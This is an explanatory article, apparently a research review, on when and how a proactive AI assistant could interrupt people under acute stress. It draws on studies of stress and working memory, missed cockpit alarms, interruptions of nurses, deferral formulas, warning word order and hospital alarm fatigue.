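# How an AI assistant should time and phrase interventions for people under acute stress

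## What does acute stress do to a person who is being advised?

A proactive assistant is an AI system that can start an exchange without being asked. On a phone, a headset or a hospital monitor, it may be listening or watching when an emergency begins, and it must then decide whether to interrupt someone who is frightened, busy or both. An intervention is any speech, display or sound from the assistant that the person did not ask for at that moment. Most of the evidence on how to intervene well comes from older fields, including the psychology of stress, hospital alerts, cockpit warnings and emergency dispatching. There are fewer experiments on AI advice under pressure, and they are more recent.

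A woman finds her father on the kitchen floor. He does not answer her, and his breathing sounds wrong. An assistant is listening through her phone, which is on the table. It has to decide whether to speak, since she may already be calling an ambulance and a second voice could slow her down. If it speaks, it has to decide whether to do so at once or wait until she has stopped shouting his name. It has to choose its words, which might be a question, an order or an explanation. It also has to choose a tone and a channel, because a calm voice, a beep and a line of text on a screen she is not looking at will reach her differently or not at all. These are four separate choices, and a mistake in one is not made up for by getting the others right.

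The daughter is an untrained bystander with no routine to fall back on, so almost everything she does next may depend on what someone tells her. A trained professional in the middle of a task, such as a pilot on approach or a surgeon with a bleeding patient, has a routine that a badly timed remark can disrupt. For a person in a panic attack or a suicidal crisis, the emergency is their own emotional state, and there may be no physical task to guide. Findings about one of these three kinds of user may not hold for the others.

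### Memory and attention

Acute stress is the short-lived physical and mental response to a current threat or demand. *Acute Stress Impacts Executive‐Social Function* describes two systems behind the physical response. The sympathetic nervous system triggers the release of norepinephrine and related messengers, and a slower pathway from the hypothalamus to the adrenal glands releases cortisol, a hormone that mobilises energy.

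The mental effects of acute stress matter more to an adviser than the physical ones, especially the effects on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and update it. Cognitive load is how much of this limited capacity a task and its instructions take up. An instruction with three conditions adds to the load of the emergency itself.

*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) is the best single summary of the damage. It pooled 51 experiments with 2,486 participants. Each experiment exposed people to a stressor and compared them with an unstressed control condition on tests of the mental abilities that psychologists call executive functions. The effect is measured by Hedges' *g*, which is the stressed group's mean minus the control group's mean, divided by the standard deviation and corrected for small samples. A negative value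 means that stress impaired performance.

| Ability | Example of a test | Effect of stress (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Does this letter match the one heard a few letters ago? | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
| Cognitive flexibility | Sorting cards by a rule that keeps changing | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |
| Cognitive inhibition | Ignoring distracting information | −0.21 | −0.38 to −0.04 |
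| Response inhibition | Holding back a practised button press | +0.30 | +0.02 to +0.57 |

These effects are small. A *g* of −0.20 puts the average stressed person at about the 42nd percentile of unstressed people. For an assistant, the most important finding is that stress does more harm when people are already near the limit of what they can keep in mind. The effect was −0.30 when the task loaded working memory heavily and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, when it did not. The harm to working memory also grew with the severity of the stressor, and it reached −0.52 under heavy load in the most carefully controlled studies.

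The other results in the table are less certain. The figure for flexibility is based on only six studies with 280 people, and a later experiment, *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching*, found a brief improvement instead. In a commentary also titled *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, Dang (2017) objected to the split between the two kinds of inhibition, arguing that Shields and colleagues had put many of the tests in the wrong category. For instance, Dang thought that repeating a list in order tested working memory. Shields (2017) replied in *Response* that the sorting followed earlier research. Given this dispute, it would be unwise to build a product on the claim that stressed people are better at stopping themselves.

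Stress can also change how people choose. A separate meta-analysis of decisions under uncertainty, summarised in *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States*, found that stress worsened decisions only when chasing rewards and taking risks was the losing strategy. One proposed reason is that stressed people decide before considering all the options.

Startle, the involuntary flinch at a sudden, intense stimulus such as a bang, is different from acute stress and much briefer. A loud alert can cause it. Surprise, the gap between what a person expected and what happened, often accompanies startle and can last longer. PsyPost reported on an eye-tracking study of 22 private pilots in a simulator, with between 15 and 2,050 flight hours each, which showed how unexpected events can disrupt a pilot's scan of the cockpit. O'Hare, one of the two researchers, said that real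 events can be confusing no matter how often a pilot has rehearsed them, and that normal information processing then breaks down for a while.

### Alarms that people do not hear

A person's attention narrows under stress or heavy load, so they take in fewer cues, mainly those that bear on what seems to be the main task. Shields and colleagues discuss a theory that stress directs limited mental resources towards whatever relates to the threat. That is useful if only the threat matters, but less so if a warning about something else goes off.

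The extreme case is inattentional deafness, in which people fail to notice an audible sound because their attention is elsewhere. *Why pilots don't always hear alarms*, in The Conversation, describes an experiment in which listeners to Strauss's *Also Sprach Zarathustra* missed an electric guitar solo in the middle of it. Frédéric Dehais and colleagues in Toulouse have looked for the same effect in pilots. In an early simulator study, *Missing critical auditory alarms in aeronautics*, Labedan, Menant and colleagues reported that 8 of 14 pilots did not mention a landing-gear alarm, and seven of those eight did not break off the landing.

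A second simulator study, *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, had a cleaner comparison, in which 28 pilots each flew two landings. In one, an alarm sounded while nothing else was wrong, and every pilot noticed it. In the other, the alarm sounded while the pilot was dealing with windshear, a dangerous sudden change in the wind, and 11 of the 28 (39%) neither reported it nor reacted properly. The order of the landings also mattered, as only three of the pilots who had first heard the alarm in the calm landing missed it later in the windshear.

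Pilots can also miss clearly audible sounds during real flight. Callan, Gateau and colleagues (2018), in *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness*, had 13 pilots fly a light aircraft and press a button whenever they heard a particular chirp. Meanwhile, an instructor diverted them to a grass airstrip that was hard to spot, cut the throttle to imitate engine failure, and had them fly low circuits. The chirps were clearly audible over the engine, but the pilots detected only 61.9% of them on average, with individual rates ranging from 35% to 84%. Their estimates of how many they had detected were off by 13 percentage points on average and by 41 at worst, so asking people whether they heard a warning is a poor way to check.

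Brain recordings suggest that pilots miss alarms because the brain responds less to the sound early on, at the stage of basic hearing. *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms* reports a motion-simulator study in which 13 pilots missed 57.7% of alarms in the difficult condition. The missed alarms produced a weaker electrical response around a tenth of a second after the sound, and Callan and colleagues saw a similar drop. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* sets out two older explanations, that pilots distrust alarms that have often been false, or that the harsh noise adds stress and their first impulse is to silence it. Both happen, but distrust does not fit the flights of Callan and colleagues, where the pilots knew that the target chirp always called for a button press.

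It is less clear which people are most at risk. *Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making* predicted that people with more working memory would hear more alarms, based on load theory, which holds that a demanding visual task leaves little capacity for processing sounds. In the motion simulator, working memory span did not predict how many alarms people heard. The only trait that did was a tendency for sight to dominate hearing.

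These miss rates should not be used directly in a design. The samples are small, and most of the studies share researchers. Callan and colleagues excluded five volunteers, some of them because they missed too few alarms to analyse, which raises the average miss rate. The chirps had nothing to do with flying the plane, so a pilot who ignored them in a tight turn was arguably setting the right priority. The experiments also raised workload and danger together, so it is unclear how much of the deafness is due to stress. They do show that when a user doesn't respond, an assistant cannot tell whether the user ignored the message or didn't hear it.

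### The inverted U

A familiar, simpler account, the Yerkes-Dodson law, holds that performance rises with arousal up to a point and then falls, forming an upside-down U on a graph. In the experiment that Robert Yerkes and John Dodson published in 1908, mice learned to tell a brighter box from a darker one and got an electric shock for mistakes. According to *Neurocognitive effects of stress*, a 2023 review, the mice learned fastest at a moderate shock when the boxes were hard to tell apart, but when they were easy to tell apart, the relation between shock strength and learning speed was a straight line.

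The original result was about how arousal and difficulty combine. The psychologist Donald Hebb left difficulty out when he drew the single curve in the 1950s, as *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* points out. *A review of music performance anxiety in the lens of stress models* makes the same correction, noting that high arousal did no harm on easy tasks. Hancock and Ganey (2003), in *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U*, add that findings about animals learning under compulsion are only tangentially relevant to people working under stress. Corbett (2015), in *From law to folklore*, goes furthest and finds no empirical basis for the law.

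Corbett's verdict is aimed at managers who keep their staff under strain in the hope of better work, and for that purpose it seems right. The version that accounts for task difficulty is still useful as a loose guide, and it is consistent with the load effect in the meta-analysis. The single curve is no use to an assistant because it has no units, does not locate the peak for any person or task, and can be fitted to almost any result afterwards. An assistant could not use it to work out an ideal level of alarm for the daughter in the kitchen.

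### Do stressed people follow AI advice more, or less?

*Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction* reports an experiment that used public health emergencies to put 36 people under low, medium or high stress before they made everyday decisions with an AI adviser. The high-stress group trusted the adviser significantly less than the low-stress group, but their decisions did not differ significantly. Interviews afterwards suggested that people kept to their own choice when it affected only themselves, and that stressed people were more willing to switch to the AI's choice when others stood to gain or lose. With about 12 people in each group, a comparison is likely to detect a difference only if it is larger than a full standard deviation, so the experiment is weak evidence that stress has no effect on decisions.

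Other researchers have used deadlines, which may cause stress but also leave people less time to check the advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed of these studies. Online volunteers used a set of logical rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a correct but second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some volunteers saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of second-best or wrong recommendations that a person followed.

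In the first experiment (159 people), each volunteer alternated between blocks with and without a timer, and overreliance on advice shown at the start did not clearly rise with the timer (from 0.51 to 0.56, p = 0.13). This design was flawed because people who had been hurried kept hurrying after the timer was gone. The second experiment (316 people) gave each person only one condition. Overreliance on advice shown at the start was 0.59 with the timer and 0.41 without it, while the time per puzzle was 41 seconds rather than 76. The difference was much smaller when people had to answer before seeing the advice (0.44 with the timer and 0.36 without it).

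Advice still helped people who were hurried. On a scale where 1 means choosing the best medicine every time, they scored 0.51 without AI and 0.74 with early advice. Relying on the AI was worthwhile for most of them, but it hurt those who relied on it most. People who overrelied in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. On hard puzzles, they got 55% right when they had advice from the start and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it.

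Experts show a milder version of this effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half of the time, they worked under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignores the AI) to 1 (adopts its figure), reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. In about 7% of cases, bad advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it did make the resulting errors larger. Experience and confidence in one's own unaided estimates were associated with less reliance. Rosbach and colleagues also note that some earlier studies found more dependence on automation under time pressure, while others found less.

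Whether the advice comes before or after the person decides may explain part of that conflict. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews two earlier experiments that seem contradictory at first. When the AI's prediction came at the start, people with less time moved away from wrong predictions less. When it came after they had decided, people with less time were less willing to accept it. In both cases they stuck to whatever came first, which psychologists call anchoring. This explanation is only a good hypothesis, because the small rise that Swaroop and colleagues saw for late advice does not fit it neatly.

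Mastrianni and colleagues' own experiment is the closest of these to an emergency. Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and other providers had limited time to decide whether simulated injured children needed a transfusion or brain surgery. They were more often right with an AI's summary and recommendation than with no AI, although the recommendation was sometimes wrong. Because everyone had limited time, the experiment cannot show how time pressure affected their decisions. *Raising the Stakes* (2025), which examined stakes rather than time pressure, found that people with more to lose took longer and still tended to defer more to an AI that was wrong, though that was a trend and not a firm result.

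Hurried people probably rely more on advice they receive before they have made up their minds, though the evidence is moderate. It is unknown whether fear or distress has the same effect. The one direct test of this found less trust and no measurable change in behaviour. For an assistant, the practical concern is making a mistake early, because a hurried person has the least time to recover from it.

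### From the laboratory to the kitchen floor

The Trier Social Stress Test is a standard way to stress volunteers. *Association of Exercise with Inhibitory Control and Prefrontal Brain Activity* describes it as giving a speech and doing mental arithmetic in front of a critical audience. Shields and colleagues graded stressors from 0 to 4 and gave this test a 3, reserving 4 for ordeals such as 90 minutes of induced hypothermia or an hour as a mock prisoner of war. Higher-graded stressors harmed working memory more, so a real emergency may well do more damage than the averages suggest.

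Real danger does not always produce that result. In *Assessment of Changes in Executive Functions and Attention of Cadets*, military cadets did better on a test of visual search and sequencing after a parachute jump. Practice could explain some of the improvement, and the cadets were no longer in danger when they took the test after landing.

A more basic mismatch is that the stressor in a typical experiment is unrelated to the test, such as giving a humiliating speech and then remembering letters, whereas the daughter's stressor is also her task. If stress does draw attention towards the threat, laboratory results may exaggerate how badly she will handle her father's breathing and understate how badly she will handle anything else, including a voice from the table. No one has tested this in volunteers with a relative's life at stake, and no one ethically could. Recordings of real emergency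 calls are a better guide to how distressed such people are. Callan and colleagues ran their study in flight because real criticality is hard to reproduce on the ground, but even there an instructor simulated the engine failures using the throttle.

Laboratory research is least informative about people in emotional crisis. Shields and colleagues included only studies of people without a known psychological or psychiatric disorder, so their figures describe healthy volunteers under brief stress.

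## When does an interruption cost least, and how much can be said in time?

Someone who breaks off a task to listen needs time to pick it up again, a delay that psychologists call the resumption lag, and may resume in the wrong place. A nurse will probably notice losing ten seconds but may not notice skipping a step.

### What a few seconds can do

*Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) examined how short an interruption can be and still cause errors. In the study, 300 students repeated a cycle of seven steps, one for each letter of the word UNRAVEL, in order. Each step was a choice about symbols on a screen. At U, for example, the student decided whether a character was underlined or italic, and at R whether it was red or yellow. Nothing on the screen showed which step came next, so the students had to remember. About every six steps,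 a box replaced the task, and the student had to copy a few characters into it before going on.

Interruptions that involved copying four characters lasted 4.4 seconds on average. Immediately afterwards, students did the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% on later steps. Interruptions that involved copying two letters lasted 2.8 seconds, and the error rates were 4.3% and 2.0%. That is about one extra error for every 25 longer interruptions and one for every 43 shorter ones. The longer interruptions slowed the next step slightly, from 2.73 to 3.04 seconds, and the shorter ones had no measurable effect on speed. Students lost their place but made no more mistakes than usual in the choices themselves, and the effect was gone one step later.

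Altmann and colleagues attribute these errors to the shift of attention. The passing of time cannot explain them, because 2.8 seconds is no longer than an ordinary step of the task. After the longer interruptions, students were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one, while in undisturbed work they were more likely to skip. A nurse who repeats a step on a drug round could give a patient a second dose.

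At a normal speaking rate of 0.3 seconds a word, 2.8 seconds is about nine words, so one sentence from an assistant could last long enough to make someone lose their place. The comparison is loose, since copying letters takes up the eyes and hands and listening does not. But the students were in no danger, and acute stress would probably make it harder to keep one's place because it impairs working memory.

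Many earlier experiments had found the opposite pattern, in which people took longer to resume but made no more errors. Altmann and colleagues suggest that the screens in those experiments held more clues, so people could spend time working out where they had been. If so, a glance at a display of the current step would help a professional recover from an interruption.

Interruptions may do less harm to tasks without a fixed sequence. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* reports no overall harm to the choices people made after an interruption. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) found that people finished interrupted tasks sooner, with no difference in quality, but felt more stress, frustration and time pressure. For a user already under acute stress, that added strain matters even if the work comes out right.

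### Interrupted nurses

The best-known field evidence is *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Woods and colleagues, 2010), a study at two teaching hospitals in Sydney. Observers shadowed 98 nurses for 505 hours as the nurses prepared and gave 4,271 medications to 720 patients. They recorded interruptions and procedural failures, such as not checking a patient's identity. The researchers then compared what each patient received with the medication chart to find clinical errors, such as a wrong dose.

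Interruptions occurred in 53% of nurses' medication administrations. Each interruption was associated with 12.1% more procedural failures and 12.7% more clinical errors. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% with no interruptions and 4.7% with four. Experienced nurses made clinical errors as often as others and skipped procedures more often.

Nurses made a clinical error in 25.3% of uninterrupted administrations and in 38.9% of those with three interruptions, but the second group contains only about 175 cases. The published counts also imply a rate of 24.7% for all interrupted administrations, slightly lower than the rate without interruptions. The evidence on clinical errors therefore depends on the administrations with several interruptions and on the statistical model. The evidence on procedural failures is firmer, because the same counts give a rate of 69.6% without interruptions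 and 78.6% with at least one. The study was observational, so complicated cases may lead to both interruptions and errors, although the association held regardless of the hospital and the nurse's characteristics.

Most hospital interruptions are probably more demanding than a sentence from a monitor would be. *The impact of interruptions on medication errors in hospitals (2017)* describes a smaller set of 56 medication rounds and preparations in which nurses stopped for 2.5 minutes on average. Nearly all of these were interrupted, so they offer no useful comparison with undisturbed work. A summary of the Sydney research in *Safety and Health Informatics in Practice* (2011) adds that some interruptions are central to safe care, and that electronic medication systems may become a new source of interruptions. Both points apply to an assistant that speaks up during a drug round.

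### Breakpoints

If interruptions do harm by making people lose their place, the obvious remedy is to wait until they finish a step. The moment between two steps is called a breakpoint. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) distinguishes three sizes. For a programmer, switching from code to a media player is a coarse breakpoint, moving between two files of the same project is a medium one, and going from editing code to testing it is a fine one.

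People largely agree on where breakpoints are. In earlier research that Iqbal and Bailey describe, observers watched videos of people folding clothes, washing dishes and making beds, and marked where one unit of action ended and the next began. Their marks generally fell within a second of each other, even though they had not done the tasks themselves. This is encouraging for an assistant that has to follow a physical task through a camera.

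In Iqbal and Bailey's controlled experiments, people resumed faster and felt less frustrated when notifications arrived at breakpoints rather than immediately, and the benefits were larger at coarser breakpoints. In one experiment they reviewed, mid-task interruptions made people take up to 27% longer, commit up to twice as many errors and feel up to twice as anxious. Breakpoints may help because mental effort briefly drops there.

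The experimenters in those studies knew the tasks in advance and triggered each notification by hand. Oasis was built to do this automatically. It monitors the user's computer activity and holds a program's notification until it detects a breakpoint of the size the program specified. *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) had found that statistical models could detect breakpoints reasonably well but were worse than expected at telling the three sizes apart. Waiting for breakpoints still reduced frustration and reaction time.

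These findings all come from desktop work, where software can track every click. A system monitoring a surgeon might detect the end of a suture, but it would have to use video and sound. A bystander doing chest compressions reaches hardly any breakpoints, and a person having a panic attack may not be doing a task with steps at all. Even for professionals, a breakpoint only marks a moment when an interruption is less disruptive, and the message may be too urgent to wait for it.

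### Speak now, or wait?

Fang, Zulfikar and colleagues (2025), in *The Goldilocks Time Window for Proactive Interventions in Wearable AI Systems*, propose that an assistant should help within a window of time that shifts with the context. Decision theory offers a way to calculate where such a window opens and closes. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, weigh the cost of interrupting a computer user against what they call the criticality of a message, meaning the expected cost of acting on it late. Researchers had already used this expected cost in emergency medicine and aerospace. A later paper by Achloptas and Horvitz, *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, works out how long to wait. Put together, their reasoning gives two conditions for speaking now:

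*p·B − c > 0*

*p·B − c > V(t)* for every later time *t*

Here *p* is the probability, given what the assistant has seen and heard, that the person needs the message. *B* is the benefit if they need it and get it at once, and *c* is the cost of interrupting them while they are busy. *V(t)* is the expected value of deferral, which means holding the message until the person is free or deadline *t* arrives, whichever comes first. All benefits and costs must be in the same unit.

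The first condition amounts to *p > c/B*. If the benefit is ten times the cost, a message is worth an interruption when there is more than a 10% chance the person needs it. Applying this rule to each warning separately can produce many false alarms, and *c* does not include how much they reduce the effectiveness of later warnings.

For the second condition, *V(t) = p·B − W(t)*, where *W(t)* is the expected cost of deferral:

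*W(t) = g(t)·[c + f(t)] + ∫₀ᵗ f(s)·[−g′(s)] ds*

The function *g(t)* is the probability that the person is still busy after *t* seconds, and *f(t)* is the expected loss from a delay of *t* seconds. If the person is still busy at the deadline, the assistant interrupts, so the first term includes the loss from both the interruption and the full delay. If they become free earlier, at time *s*, only the delay up to *s* counts. The integral adds up these cases, with *−g′(s)* giving the likelihood that the person becomes free at time *s*. The expected loss from speaking immediately is *W(0) = c*, so the second condition means that no wait has a lower expected loss.

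In an example with invented numbers, a nurse is drawing up a drug when an assistant notices that another patient's syringe pump will run dry in three minutes. Changing the syringe takes one minute, so the nurse must hear about it within 120 seconds. Interrupting does 10 units of harm. Waiting does no harm before the deadline and 100 units after it. The nurse has the same chance of becoming free in each second of being busy, and takes 40 seconds on average, so the chance of still being busy after 120 seconds is *e*⁻³, or about 5%.

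Now suppose that the assistant has noticed a loose breathing tube instead, and the harm grows by one unit every second from the start.

| What the assistant does | Expected cost, pump | Expected cost, breathing tube |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks now | 10 | 10 |
| Waits until the nurse is free, for at most 120 seconds | 0.5 | 38.5 |
| Waits until the nurse is free, however long that takes | 5 | 40 |

For the pump, deferral with a deadline removes 95% of the expected harm from interrupting. Without the deadline, the 5% risk of speaking too late adds ten times as much expected harm as the occasional interruption would have. For the breathing tube, even a short wait is a mistake. Each second gives the nurse a one-in-forty chance of becoming free, which would avoid 10 units of harm, so waiting a second saves 0.25 units on average but adds one unit through delay. When delay adds harm faster than waiting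 can save it, the assistant should speak immediately, whatever the person is doing.

Achloptas and Horvitz also offer a quick test for messages whose value falls slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. Under this test, the assistant waits until the person is free if there are fewer than two moments at which the rate of loss equals the expected saving from waiting. The test assumes that delay does little harm at first. In an emergency where the harm starts at full speed, there may be only one such moment or none, so using the test unchanged could make the assistant wait when delay is most harmful.

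Deferring a message until the recipient is free seems easy in office work. Achloptas and Horvitz logged 4,803 busy periods among 113 of their colleagues at Microsoft over three working days. The average period lasted 43 seconds, and the great majority ended within two minutes. But a message that arrives at random is more likely to land in a long period than a short one, so the average remaining wait would be about 53 seconds, given the spread they report. In a resuscitation, a rescuer may stay busy until someone else takes over, so waiting for a free moment could gain almost nothing.

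The formula's costs are also hard to estimate. Some of the research on office workers asked what people would pay to avoid an interruption, which is not a practical way to find *c* for a paramedic. The formula also assumes that interrupting a free person has no cost. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, tested a side panel of suggestions on 16 people who were waiting for an AI agent to finish a job. The panel helped them stay focused, but suggestions that came too often or were too many steps ahead added to their mental load, even though they had nothing else to do.

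### A warning takes time to say

The deferral formula treats a message as if all of it arrived as soon as the assistant starts speaking. This simplification hardly matters when the deadline is two minutes away, but it matters a great deal for a driver who is about to hit something.

*Timing the Message* (Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of Southern California and the Toyota Research Institute, gives the fullest treatment of this problem. It describes a spoken message by its topic, the number of words after which the listener knows what to do (*k*), and the total number of words (*l*). In "Slow down for incoming traffic", *k* is 2 and *l* is 5. It describes the listener by the reaction delay between understanding the instruction and starting to act (*d*ᵣ), and by how long they keep acting on it (the follow-through, *d*_f). Time is measured in words, at about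 0.3 seconds each. A message that begins at time *t* changes what the person does from *t + k + d*ᵣ until *t + k + d*ᵣ *+ d*_f. Outside that period, they carry on with their own plan.

The assistant learned when to speak through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts towards those that earn more reward. At each time step, a small neural network used the recent history of the situation to choose whether to speak, on what topic, and with what values of *k* and *l*. The assistant then took a matching sentence from a database of sentences that a language model had written in advance. The language model had also estimated how much of the instruction a listener would have understood after each word. The assistant could cut off or replace a message if the situation changed.

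Hsu and colleagues tested the assistant in simple simulations where it could see something the simulated person could not. In one, a pilot had to land a spacecraft while avoiding invisible danger zones. In another, a driver who expected merging cars to give way passed three points where they did not. An earlier version of *Timing the Message* (Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues, 2025) lists the rewards for the landing task, including 300 points for a safe landing, −300 for a crash, −20 for entering a danger zone and −1 for starting a message. The small penalty for speaking discouraged unnecessary messages without making silence the better choice in an emergency.

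The main comparison was between assistants trained with different assumptions about delay. The table shows the share of runs that ended safely and reached the goal.

| What the assistant allowed for in training | Piloting | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| No delays at all | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Time to speak | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Time to speak and time to react | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Almost all the improvement came from allowing for the time it takes to speak. The further gain from allowing for reactions was not statistically significant (p = 0.16 and 0.14), although Hsu and colleagues expect it to matter more when messages are very short. In the driving task, the assistant that ignored delays issued 58 messages per 100 time steps, and the driver followed through on only 4% of them.

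In the piloting task, success stayed between 94% and 98% when the pilot's reaction delay was two time steps or fewer. At three steps, about 0.9 seconds, it fell to zero for assistants trained on a range of delays centred on two. An assistant trained on exactly three steps succeeded only 11% of the time. Some of this must be due to the speed of the game, so 0.9 seconds is not a general limit. But when events move that fast, better timing cannot make up for a listener's slow reactions, and some other protection has to act first.

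Longer messages made no difference in piloting but helped in driving, where complete sentences such as "Speed up for 5 seconds" succeeded 97% of the time and bare commands 93%. The driving result is less informative than it looks, because the model assumed that a longer message would make the driver keep up the action for longer. In a harder version of the landing task, the assistant that allowed for both delays began with short warnings and moved to longer messages once the descent had slowed and there was time to listen.

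Every person in these experiments was simulated, so the pilot and driver could not panic, nor could they miss an alarm as real pilots often did in the studies of inattentional deafness. A language model estimated when a listener would understand, and Hsu and colleagues leave checking those estimates against real people to future work. The experiments are good evidence that an assistant has to plan for the length of its own sentences, but only weak evidence of how often its advice would succeed on a road.

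### Action first, reason after

The basic arithmetic also applies outside the simulation. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) on a motorway is approaching a merging vehicle, and an assistant says, "Slow down, car merging from your left." The driver knows what to do after the first two words, which take 0.6 seconds. Reacting takes another 0.6 seconds, or two time steps in the model, so the driver starts to slow down after 1.2 seconds, when the car has travelled 36 metres. The driver is already reacting while the assistant says the other five words.

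Another assistant says, "There is a car merging from your left, so slow down." This sentence has 11 words, takes 3.3 seconds to say, and puts the instruction at the end. The driver reacts after 3.9 seconds, having travelled 117 metres. Both sentences contain the same information, but with this word order the driver travels 81 metres further before reacting.

Hsu and colleagues based their 0.6-second reaction delay on earlier research into drivers in real traffic, but a driver taken by surprise may need longer. If we assume a delay of 1.5 seconds, the first sentence takes effect after 2.1 seconds and 63 metres, and the second after 4.8 seconds and 144 metres. The difference is still 81 metres, because a slower reaction delays both sentences equally. A real driver might guess the instruction from "There is a car merging" and brake before the sentence ends, which would narrow the gap, but a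 distracted driver can't be relied on to do this.

The same sum gives the number of words an assistant can afford before the listener knows what to do:

*words before action ≤ (time left − reaction time − time the action needs) ÷ 0.3*

If a collision is three seconds away and braking needs one second, a reaction time of 0.6 seconds leaves 1.4 seconds for a warning, enough for four words. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds leaves half a second, which is enough for one word, such as "Brake", but not for a sentence that begins with "There is". If there isn't time for even one word, the assistant can only use a sound or an automatic response.

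The action should come first and the reason after it. Hsu and colleagues reach the same order by dividing messages into what to do, how to do it and why, and putting the "what" first when time is short. They still want the reason included when there is room for it, because a driver who hears only "Slow down!" may brake too hard and be hit from behind.

They also allow exceptions when there is time. Opening with a short reason can make an instruction more believable, and a word such as "slowly" may need to come before the verb if the person is handling something delicate. A pilot with several minutes to choose an airport can use the reason before the recommendation. A delay of two or three seconds matters less for the daughter in the kitchen than it does on a motorway, but putting the instruction first still helps her. "Lay him flat on his back" gives her something to do straight away, whereas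 an explanation first would be one more thing to hold in mind. Dispatchers' scripts go further and give callers one action at a time.

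## Why do clinicians stop heeding alerts, and what restores their attention?

A well-timed warning that states the action first can still fail if the listener no longer takes its source seriously. After many false or useless warnings, people respond to them less and less. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue, or usually alert fatigue when the warnings are on-screen messages. Most of the research is on trained professionals who use the same system every day, so it applies best to an assistant that works beside a nurse or doctor.

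### Alarms at the bedside

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). There were 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. The 381,560 audible alarms came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes, even though the hospital reserved sound for alarms it considered clinically important.

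Four nurse scientists then compared 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms with the recorded traces. They judged 88.8% to be false, meaning that the patient did not have the rhythm the alarm indicated. One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms they checked, because the heart signal was too weak in some leads for the monitor to count the beats properly. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the rest must have been false too. The share of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood, to 97% for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm.

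Many of the true alarms did not call for treatment either. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can kill, set off 168 true alarms, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines support drug treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, so the staff could not ignore this kind of alarm.

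Some alarms had mundane causes. Toothbrushing can produce a trace that looks like a deadly heart rhythm. One patient's monitor gave an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days because the patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135, the alarm limit was 130, and nobody changed the settings.

Drew and colleagues also describe a patient's death at a prestigious medical centre, which made the news in 2010. The monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Busy pilots often miss clearly audible alarms, so some of the staff may not have heard these at all.

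Newer counts are also high. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* (2024) reports about 123 alarms per bed per day in two ordinary units, and 142 and 157 in two COVID-19 units. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) counted 396,011 alarms in two months at three Swedish hospitals, or one every 30 seconds in each of the two larger departments and one every two minutes in the rural one. About 85% were technical alarms, often caused by a loose sensor.

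The share of false alarms is less certain. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (2024) cites a count in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and only 15.3% were false. Differing definitions may explain part of the conflict with Drew and colleagues' result, because they checked only six types of rhythm alarm, and an alarm can be valid without giving anyone a reason to act.

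### When dismissing an alert is the right decision

Medication alerts appear on a doctor's screen during prescribing, for example when two drugs interact. A doctor overrides an alert by dismissing it without doing what it advises. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Reviewers who checked the records afterward judged from 29.4% to 100% of these overrides appropriate. Often the patient had already tolerated the drug, or the doctor planned to watch for side effects.

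An override rate alone therefore does not measure harm. In a study by Nanji and colleagues that the review includes, clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients' kidney function. The study's reviewers approved of 92% of the allergy overrides but only 12% of the kidney overrides. Clinicians therefore wrongly dismissed about 6 of every 100 allergy alerts and 69 of every 100 kidney alerts.

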